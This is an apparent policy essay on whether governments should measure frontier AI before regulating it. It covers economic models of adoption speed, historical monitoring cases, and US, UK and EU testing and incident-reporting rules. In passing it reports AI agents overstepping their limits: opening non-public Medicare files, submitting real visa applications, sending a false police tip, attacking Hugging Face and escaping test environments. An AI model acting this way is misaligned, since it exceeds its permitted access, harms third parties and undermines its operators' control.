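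In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is still 8.4%, and after 40 it is 3.3%. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, reaching full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The published version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) limits this result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

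This society adopts slowly to limit how many industries are stuck if the news is bad. A society that watched just as carefully but adopted everything at once would learn the same facts but could do much less about them.

Gans makes a different assumption about learning. In his model, people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that harm, if it occurs, subtracts 4 in each, and that the chance of harm is 26%. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption loses an average of 0.04 per period, so society should not adopt. But if society can withdraw the technology, it should adopt fully. It expects to lose 0.04 in the first period, learns for certain whether there is harm, and has a 74% chance of going on to a benefit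 worth 0.9. The expected total gain is about 0.63.

If adoption is permanent, adopting fully loses about 0.08. The best choice is a partial rollout, at about 47% of full scale, which gains about 0.12. So even when society can't undo adoption, a somewhat pessimistic government may want some use to learn from it. An optimistic government should hold back from full adoption in that case.

Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which researchers discover the harm without any public use. Government capability tests are an example, since they make it possible to learn about a system without releasing it. But some harms, such as the effect on schools once every pupil has a chatbot, depend on how people adapt, and monitoring cannot observe them until companies release the product.

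He also proposes that governments fund research into neglected designs, so that a safer one exists if they ever need it. This would keep choices open without restricting anyone. By the time a harm appears, the whole industry may depend on one design, and a regulator then has no good alternative to steer companies towards. Something similar happened with nuclear power, where military priorities shaped the early choice of reactor design.

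Guerreiro and colleagues model a regulator that can block the release of an AI system and learn from its use. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, which can't observe the developer's beliefs. Taxes work badly because an optimistic developer expects to pay little for harm it thinks unlikely. Under the best policy, the regulator either allows a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it.

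They see an example in Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic began in April 2026. Anthropic chose that restriction itself, whereas the regulator in their scheme could impose one. The scheme also depends on being able to withdraw a release, because if the release is permanent, nobody can use the information a trial yields. It therefore suits a model that a company runs on its own servers much better than one whose weights anyone can download.

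### Why a speed limit does what observation can't

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides each period how far to scale up a technology, which may be good or bad for society. The company can raise or hold the scale but never lower it. Everyone learns more about the technology as the scale rises and as time passes. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it may ignore part of the harm or capture an outsized share of the gains.

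A small example with invented numbers shows why scale matters. A technology can reach any level from 0 to 10. Each level is worth 1 a year if the technology is safe and costs 3 a year if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 20%. Monitoring reveals the truth after one year. Society's expected total over two years depends on whether there is monitoring, and on whether the government holds the level at 0 for the first year:

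| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 4 | 4 |
| Limit in the first year | 2 | 8 |

Without a limit, the technology goes straight to level 10. Monitoring then adds nothing, because the level can't fall even if the technology turns out to be dangerous. A limit without monitoring only wastes a year. Using both doubles the expected total, because the government can release the technology if it is safe and keep it at zero if it isn't. The company won't wait voluntarily if it bears little of the harm. If it loses only 0.5 per level each year when the technology is dangerous, it expects 14 from going ahead at once and 8 from waiting.

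A speed limit keeps a choice open because the level the technology reaches today is the lowest level available tomorrow. Monitoring can change a government's view of which level is best, but only a limit keeps the lower levels available.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a more general result for a regulator that doesn't know how the company learns or how much harm the company ignores. The regulator judges each policy by its result with whichever company would make that policy perform worst. It works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information. It then sets that schedule as a maximum, revises it as news arrives, and lets the company go slower. No combination of taxes and limits has a better worst case.

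The proof compares the result with what the regulator could achieve by steering the technology itself. The regulator can't guarantee more than that, because the company may know nothing extra. It also never gets less, because a company that cares too little about harm but still goes slower than the limit must have good reason for caution, and society gains from that caution at least as much as the company does. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never want to replace partway through, so it works even if nobody trusts the government to keep its promises. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for learning by doing alone, with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

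The theorem doesn't imply that governments should slow AI now. If a regulator would choose to move as fast as the companies do, its speed limit wouldn't slow them, and the policy would amount to monitoring. Measuring first is therefore a bet that the right speed limit wouldn't yet slow the companies. Koh and Sanguanmoo have some sympathy with that bet. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, they called the 2023 open letter for a pause on training models beyond GPT-4 premature in hindsight. They argued that stronger models had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

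Their model has a single company and no foreign rival, so it can't show how long one country's limit would keep a choice open. They also don't say who should set the limit or how a government would enforce it. In the model, the regulator can always see how far the technology has gone and can stop the company there. A real government would need records of chips and training runs to do either, so some of the monitoring has to come before a speed limit, too.

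## Does measuring first lead to rules or postpone them?

Critics of measurement-first policy see it as a substitute for action, because a government that pays for monitoring can claim to be dealing with a problem while it puts off any rule that would cost companies money. Opponents of the rule can ask to wait for the results, and then ask for better data. If the critics are right, the policy isn't low-regret for a government that would otherwise have regulated.

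AI regulation is too recent to show how often measuring first leads to rules or postpones them, but governments have faced similar choices elsewhere. Europe's carbon market, American research on acid rain and the seismic monitoring of nuclear tests all involved a large measurement effort and a major rule, though the measurements mattered in very different ways.

### Europe's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System started in January 2005 with a pilot phase that ran until the end of 2007. Each power station or factory in the scheme had to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. Companies could trade allowances, so the total number governments issued capped emissions. Governments had no verified emissions figures for individual sites when they set the caps, so they relied on estimates.

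The first verified emissions figures came out on 15 May 2006. *Over-Allocation or Abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) found that 2005 emissions were about 4% below the number of allowances. With a second year of data, *Over-allocation or abatement* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) put the gap at about 3%. Traders had been paying for allowances expecting them to be scarce. The price collapsed, and by 2007 a pilot-phase allowance was worth almost nothing.

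A surplus of allowances can come from real emissions cuts as well as from loose caps. Suppose a country issued allowances for 100 tonnes and its companies emitted 96. If they would have emitted 101 tonnes without the scheme, they cut 5 tonnes and the cap was slightly tight. If they would have emitted 96 tonnes anyway, the cap achieved nothing. Telling these cases apart means estimating what companies would otherwise have emitted, which is hard without verified figures from before 2005. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009) made this estimate from historical industrial emissions and concluded that governments had issued too many allowances in some places and too few in others, and that companies had also made real cuts.

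The measurements clearly changed the rule. The European Commission used the verified figures to set lower caps for the next trading period, which began in 2008. (A recession then cut emissions and created a new surplus, so good data on the past didn't guarantee a good cap.)

The data had this effect partly because the pilot phase had an end date. Governments had to set new caps for the next period, and the first verified figures arrived about a year and a half before it began. Companies also had to report their emissions to take part in the scheme.

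Europe adopted its carbon market rules before it had good emissions data, and the rules then produced better data. A year or two of compulsory reporting before trading began would probably have prevented much of the surplus of allowances, but it would also have delayed the scheme. The mistake did limited harm because the first caps were too loose and expired after three years. The carbon market therefore supports starting with a weak rule that has an expiry date at least as much as it supports measuring before regulating.

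### Acid rain

The United States measured first with acid rain. President Carter proposed ten years of research in August 1979, and Congress authorised it in June 1980, according to the National Academies. The resulting National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) cost at least $500 million. GAO, Congress's auditor, described its purpose as helping to resolve the scientific uncertainties and determine whether and how the government should control acid rain.

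Partway through the decade, a House subcommittee chairman who was worried about NAPAP's progress asked GAO to review, among other things, how far the programme had turned its research into assessments that Congress could use.

NAPAP's main findings appeared in 1990 and pleased neither side. As Reason's *No Pap* (1990) reported, industrial emissions of sulphur and nitrogen had caused most of the acidification of lakes and streams in the eastern United States, which industry had denied. But NAPAP found that only 4% of the lakes it sampled were acidic, and it found no evidence of damage to crops. Later that year, Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments, which required power plants to cut both pollutants and created a market in sulphur dioxide allowances.

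People still disagree about whether the research informed this law or merely came before it. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* presents the law as NAPAP's legacy. Russell, in *NAPAP*, concluded that the programme had produced an unprecedented body of research but its influence on the law was "virtually nil". He blamed NAPAP for assessing its findings inadequately and communicating them too late, and politicians for wanting a law more than a full explanation of the science. Looking back on the programme, Anthony Janetos, who took part in it, still treated "whether the science really affected policy decisions" as a question to examine.

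Russell's view fits the evidence better. If Congress had been waiting for NAPAP's findings, a report of few acidic lakes and unharmed crops should have led to a weak law or none. The strongest counterargument is that NAPAP confirmed the cause of acid rain, so industry could no longer plausibly deny responsibility. But scientists had other evidence of the cause. The ecologist Gene Likens and his colleagues had been recording the chemistry of rain and streams in New Hampshire since 1963, and their data linked acid rain to burning fossil fuels. Likens briefed President Reagan in 1983, but the law passed under Reagan's successor. Likens told CBS News' *What happened to acid rain* that "it took 27 years."

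It is harder to say whether NAPAP delayed the law. The ten-year programme gave opponents a respectable reason to wait until 1990. But the change of president explains the timing about as well as the end of the research does, so nobody can show that Congress would have acted sooner without the programme.

Monitoring made a clearer contribution after the law passed. Over the next 25 years, researchers collected rain samples at more than 250 stations, which let them check whether the cuts were working. Congress also told NAPAP to keep reporting, and NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* later listed harms to public health, visibility and sensitive forests as well as the acid lakes. A government that decided based only on the 1990 findings about lakes and crops would have missed some of the reasons to act.

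### The nuclear test ban

Governments began arguing about how to monitor a nuclear test ban almost 40 years before they agreed on one. In 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out whether they could detect a secret test. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that they agreed about most kinds of test, since an explosion in the air or the ocean is easy to detect. But a deep underground explosion is detectable only by its seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake.

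The British proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts. It would have correctly identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, leaving inspectors to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviet Union estimated 20 of these unidentified earthquakes a year, and the United States estimated 100. Once treaty talks began, the Americans presented new data suggesting that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union refused to consider the data.

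The two sides then haggled over the number of inspections. The United States came down from 28 a year to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary at the time, later denied that the failure to agree a complete nuclear test ban was a failure of measurement, although it looks like one. He wrote that President Kennedy had given up on a complete ban because he thought the Senate would never ratify one. Schmalberger (1991) quotes McNamara in *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* and concludes from three decades of test ban talks that a dispute over verification could "hide a lack of political will".

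In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts to design a seismic monitoring system. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had realised that occasional meetings of experts would never produce one. By 1978 the group had settled on a design with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data and international centres to analyse them. It then tested the design on natural earthquakes, as Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, describes:

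| Test | Participation | What it tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Stations sent a few measurements of each signal to three data centres |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Stations also sent full digital recordings, and a fourth centre joined |
| 1995–2000 | 133 stations, with 60 countries taking part | One centre collected and analysed data continuously |

For most of this time there was no prospect of a treaty. The test ban was the first item on the conference's agenda for more than ten years, but governments only discussed it. Negotiations opened in January 1994, but not because of the seismologists' work. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* attributes them mainly to the end of the Cold War and to years of campaigning.

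Their work did affect what happened next. The negotiating mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, told diplomats to take the group's work into account. The treaty's seismic network follows the 1978 design, and its three other networks, which listen for sound in the air and the ocean and sample the air for radioactive material, follow the same model. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, less than three years after the talks began. The diplomats would probably have needed longer if they had first had to repeat the arguments of 1958. (Dahlman chaired the group and Console was a member, so both had reason to think well of it, but the treaty's design bears them out.)

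Even so, measurement has not brought the treaty into force, though the monitoring network is operating. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Woo and Hoell's *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force* describes worries about verification as key to that vote, despite two decades of work on the problem. UNIDIR puts more weight on party politics. In September 2026, Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* reported that the treaty was still not in force, but that the states that signed it were complying.

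Dahlman wrote that the group's work was "not seen as a substitute for political negotiations", nor as a promise to start them. A busy technical committee may have made it easier for governments to keep putting off negotiations, but they had also avoided a full ban before the group existed.

### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma." If they act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may leave society exposed.

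The dilemma hardly arises for some harms. In 2025 the experts judged that AI was already contributing to scams, fake intimate images, bias and loss of privacy. They had weaker evidence for large effects on employment, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and people losing control of AI systems. Some of that evidence has since become stronger, most obviously with the attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

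Many people respond to the dilemma by asking for evidence first. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he said policy should rest on "empirical evidence and science". In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers said the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Companies may also avoid creating evidence of danger, so a government that waits for them to volunteer it may not get it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because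 a court might later see the documents.

There is also more evidence about harms that are easy to study or have happened before. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that many tests meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflect how capable it is. A record without accidents is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it.

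Their most serious charge is that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to postpone regulation. Casper and colleagues, following the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, count acid rain as another example. In 1965, a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". People can misuse the argument, as these cases show, but it doesn't follow that everyone who makes it about AI is doing so. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating the supporters of evidence-based policy as a single camp.

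Casper and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

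The distinction also changes how accurate a rule has to be. A badly chosen compute threshold can keep a harmless model off the market if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers only registration, the company just has to file some extra paperwork.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this sort, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. A less familiar one would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors', which would give companies a reason to keep good records. Most of the 15 don't limit what a company may release, so they count as monitoring.

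### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025 the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article and three others published a more detailed proposal. (Eight of the twenty also worked on the California report by Bommasani and colleagues.) They too thought that governments should respond to the dilemma by producing evidence, and warned that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used uncertainty to block regulation.

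| Question | The twenty researchers | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | Governments should encourage it, with outside testers | Governments can require it, with outside assessors |
| Disclosure of safety practices | Compulsory, and public where possible | Compulsory, with a redacted version for the public |
| Harm after release | Monitor it and set standards for reporting it | Require reports on use, effects and incidents |
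| Outside researchers | Protect them from legal action | Make developers document what protection they offer |
| Compute thresholds | Don't rely on them alone | Acceptable for process rules |
| Rules that limit developers | Need strong evidence (from the 2024 article) | Weak evidence may justify delay, but not always |

The proposals are similar enough that a government could start on most of the list without deciding which is right. They differ mainly on how much to make mandatory and how far a lack of evidence should count against stricter rules.

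Two of Casper and colleagues' complaints about the 2024 article apply less to the July proposal, which came out after they wrote. They called the article's milestones "unworkably vague", and the proposal is more specific. They also pointed out that five of the seventeen authors had ties to AI or technology companies that the article did not disclose. The July proposal lists such ties, including part-time work for Meta and consulting for Nvidia.

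The two groups would still disagree if years of monitoring produced only suggestive evidence of a severe danger. Under the 2024 standard, a government should probably keep waiting, while Casper and colleagues would allow it to act. This disagreement matters most for unprecedented harms, because strong evidence may not appear until the harm occurs. The disagreement also depends on what counts as evidence. Health regulators usually want trials or data on actual patients, whereas economic policymakers routinely act on forecasts. A government that applied the medical standard to loss of control over AI might never see evidence that met it.

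Some critics fear that monitoring will lead to heavy rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this could happen only if the information persuaded decision-makers, which is the purpose of collecting it. Their reply assumes that officials read the information fairly, and an official looking for a reason to regulate may not. But the critics' objection would rule out almost any official inquiry into a new technology.

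Neither proposal would have prevented what happened to NAPAP, which gathered plenty of evidence that nobody was required to act on. The twenty researchers come closer to a remedy by recommending future work on "if-then" protocols, which trigger a response when a condition is met. They note that governments already use such protocols in fiscal policy and disaster planning. People who disagree about when a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does.

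### When measurement leads to action

Europe's emissions data and NAPAP's findings differed most in whether anyone had to use them. European governments needed new caps by 2008, and verified emissions were the obvious starting point. Congress had set no date for deciding about acid rain, and no finding would have committed it to controls. So little stopped NAPAP's researchers from treating research as the end product, which Russell thought was one of their mistakes.

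The Group of Scientific Experts had no deadline either, but it gave negotiators a working system they could adopt instead of findings to interpret. The design also kept its value while governments delayed, because earthquakes behaved in 1996 as they had in 1978. METR's enlarged set of AI tasks, by contrast, became too easy for the best models within months. A government can't prepare a test of AI capabilities and keep it until a rule is politically possible. Methods for locating chips and inspecting data centres should last longer, and they are the closest equivalent in AI to the seismic network.

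In both American acid rain policy and the test ban, the willingness to act seems to have come from something other than measurement. Supporters of monitoring can accept this, because they mostly claim that monitoring prepares a government to regulate well, but it is a problem for anyone who expects the findings themselves to persuade reluctant politicians.

Three cases chosen in hindsight can't prove much, and these are biased because all three ended in an agreed rule. They can't show how often governments measure something for years and then do nothing. Programmes that led to no rule are also harder to find because few people write about them. Other explanations also fit the outcomes. For example, Europe had already agreed to limit emissions when its data arrived, while Congress was still arguing about whether to control acid rain, and that difference may have mattered more than any deadline.

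## What have governments done with AI monitoring so far?

NAPAP spent ten years producing findings that Congress had no duty to use, and American monitoring of frontier AI has had the same weakness. Since 2023 the US government has asked developers for reports, tested their models and offered to examine new ones before release, but no law requires officials to act on the results. UK AISI has no powers, though it appears to have more influence on its own government. The European Commission can demand information about a model and order the company to withdraw it.

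### What the 2023 executive order collected

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department much the same information that the department's proposed 2024 rule would have collected every quarter. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the law to make developers report. When the department proposed the 2024 rule that September, it mentioned a pilot survey from earlier in the year.

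So the department probably collected at least one round of answers from companies, but they are not public. The quarterly reports never began, because the rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A survey that nobody repeated would count as measurement in Whittlestone and Clark's sense, but not as monitoring. There is no public sign that the survey changed any decision.

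### CAISI's tests and the Mythos restriction

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have had only a small part in these decisions.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Mythos and Fable restriction as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; former White House AI adviser David Sacks; and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. But Wiles and Bessent were the ones who pressed the Commerce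 Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI's evaluations apparently had little influence on what happened.

If that account is right, the test was worth close to nothing in the sense of the worked example, because hardly any result would have changed what officials did. (The account relies partly on unnamed sources, and officials may have absorbed more of the technical findings than it suggests.)

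The information that changed officials' minds came from an AI developer. Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the administration's attitude beginning with that announcement, after officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. A government can evidently act on what a company discloses about itself. The extra value of a government's own tests depends on whether they find things that companies miss or withhold.

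The episode also fits Winter and Bullock's prediction that an unprepared government will regulate clumsily. The administration intervened even though the United States had no law for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Transformer calls the administration's response chaotic.

CAISI had other setbacks that year. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued, so officials could still see the results, but outside researchers could no longer check them. By August members of Congress were asking why publication had stopped, according to the Associated Press.

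The tests may also need to change. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Older methods check only the end result, such as whether the agent booked the right flight, and can miss serious mistakes along the way. Most of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 involved such mistakes.

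### Voluntary access before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a scheme for early government access to frontier models. A developer could let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk. The government can therefore examine a model under the scheme only if the developer agrees, and a bad result gives it no new power to act.

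The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. The document was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

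Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. Secrecy about which results would lead the government to act is harder to justify. If outsiders don't know which findings would count as alarming, they can't object when officials see one and do nothing.

In late September six companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the first deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Officials can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but the auditors will work for the companies, and the accord is not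 legally binding.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI can't compel a developer to do anything, yet it appears to get more use out of its tests than CAISI does. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published notes on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, so its results can quickly reach someone who can act on them.

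This is better evidence of access than of effect. Companies choose which findings to publish, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately. AISI also has several times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff, which could explain much of the difference. None of these examples shows AISI preventing a release. If a company refused to fix a dangerous flaw, AISI would have to persuade a minister or a regulator to step in.

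The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

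In the EU, a test result can lead to a binding order without new legislation, so the scheme is regulation as well as monitoring. The Commission's powers to issue these orders were only four months old at the start of December, so it was too early to tell how willing it is to use them. An order would cover only the EU market, and the model could stay on sale elsewhere.

### What a reporting duty could change

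On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out what its agent had done, depending on which day in August it found out. The government learned of it 10 to 40 days after that. Whichever day it was, detection took more than half of the total delay.

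A reporting duty mainly shortens the time between a developer learning of an event and reporting it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would give a developer seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. In the Medicare case, that deadline would have brought the report forward by 3 to 33 days. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit would have brought it forward by 7 to 37 days, if the event had met that bill's definition of a critical safety incident. Neither deadline would have prevented the intrusion, but an earlier report could have let officials secure the files and look for similar access elsewhere.

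Moran's bill would probably have covered the event, since it applies when a model tries to gain unauthorised access to systems. The report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, which could have shared it with other American agencies and would have had to inform congressional leaders. But the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the victim, so Australia could still have waited until September to hear about it.

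*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that follows the same pattern. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay, most of which passed before the company knew about the tip.

A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does nothing to shorten the time before discovery. It can even favour a developer that monitors its agents poorly, because the deadline starts later. For incidents to be detected sooner, a rule would have to require developers to log their agents' actions and review the logs within a fixed time. In October three federal agencies published ten practices along these lines, including keeping logs that are hard to tamper with and searching for unexpected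 activity, but the practices are voluntary and cover only training and evaluation.

### Washington asks for incident reports

The federal government began pressing for incident reports after another Anthropic disclosure in October. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

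The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up on 4 October, responded that developers must report such incidents immediately. It called reporting a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing Axios, notes that the available account specified no way to check compliance and no penalty.

The federal practices at least define what developers should report. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications seem to fit, since nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the real site. The agencies define near misses separately and ask for those too. ExecutiveGov's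 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that CAISI developed the document with the NSA and CISA, drawing partly on its experience of testing frontier models. The testing office thus helped produce something a later reporting law could use, as Winter and Bullock would hope.

Agreeing on definitions early is useful because it can take years. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

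Companies also have reasons to say as little as possible. Hoefer notes that an honest report, which explains what failed and when engineers knew, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In November the task force urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. This gives up some accountability in exchange for information, which is a poor exchange if companies would have had to report anyway. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, had already said in October that it was considering a compulsory system, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reported. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February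 2027.

### Which laws and bills could stop a release?

By early December 2026, at least four states had passed frontier AI laws, but Congress had passed none. The state laws only produce information, while several federal bills would also let the government stop a model.

| Law or bill | Status | What it makes known | Could it stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety plans and critical incidents | No |
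| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans and incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Whether developers comply, through annual audits | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | In a House committee | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, under revision | Safety plans, incidents and outside reviews | Yes, by emergency order |
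| AI Kill Switch Act | House proposal | Incidents | It could shut down a model already running |
| American AI Security Act | In two House committees | Results of NSA tests before release | Yes, with exceptions |

Tam's *United States* gives the dates for the three state laws in the table. Connecticut, the fourth state, has a narrower law on how companies report risks internally and on protecting whistleblowers. California may soon go further. On 18 November Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state set safety standards itself, require independent tests at every stage of development and have the authority to order an emergency shutdown. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. This is some evidence that monitoring leads to stricter rules.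 But the announcement cited dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Developers had disclosed several of these without any duty to do so under California law, so SB 53 may have had little to do with the recommendations.

Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California runs its law matters beyond the state. Federal proposals already borrow from the law, but they could also replace it, since several would override state laws. Bullock thinks the June draft of the Great American AI Act is the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override state laws. Khan warns of a gap if Congress cancels state laws before the federal government has the staff and tests to take over.

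#### Bills that only inform

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to pure monitoring. Developers would have to report attempts by a model to evade human control, thefts of model weights, and capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons. They would also have to report evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research unprompted, if that could have serious implications for national security or public safety. IFP would keep reporting voluntary for much of that information. Near misses would count if only luck prevented the harm. Fines would be up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

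The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using the reports to regulate the company that sent them, except to prevent or reduce a risk to national security or public safety. The exception matters because reports that nobody could act on would be nearly worthless, and it is broad enough to cover most of what the reports would be about. Congress, which would receive word of urgent reports within 48 hours, could also pass a new law in response. The ban would therefore mostly stop agencies from penalising companies over routine reports. That is a reasonable concession to encourage candour, though the wording leaves a lot of room for legal dispute.

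OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory tests that also would not give the government a veto. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release its model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. Publication would put some pressure on the developer and reverse the current halt to CAISI's reports. Khan objects that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish tests on time.

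#### Bills that could stop a model

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is stricter but has the same weakness. The NSA would have 30 days to test a model before release and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. With too few testers, the NSA would therefore let dangerous models through by default, which is a good argument for training testers before passing the rule.

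The FRONTIER Act would apply later and more rarely. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development and a company's internal use, so the secretary could suspend a model before its release. Tests timed for the release date would come too late for that. The power would still be hard to use well without regular information about models inside the companies.

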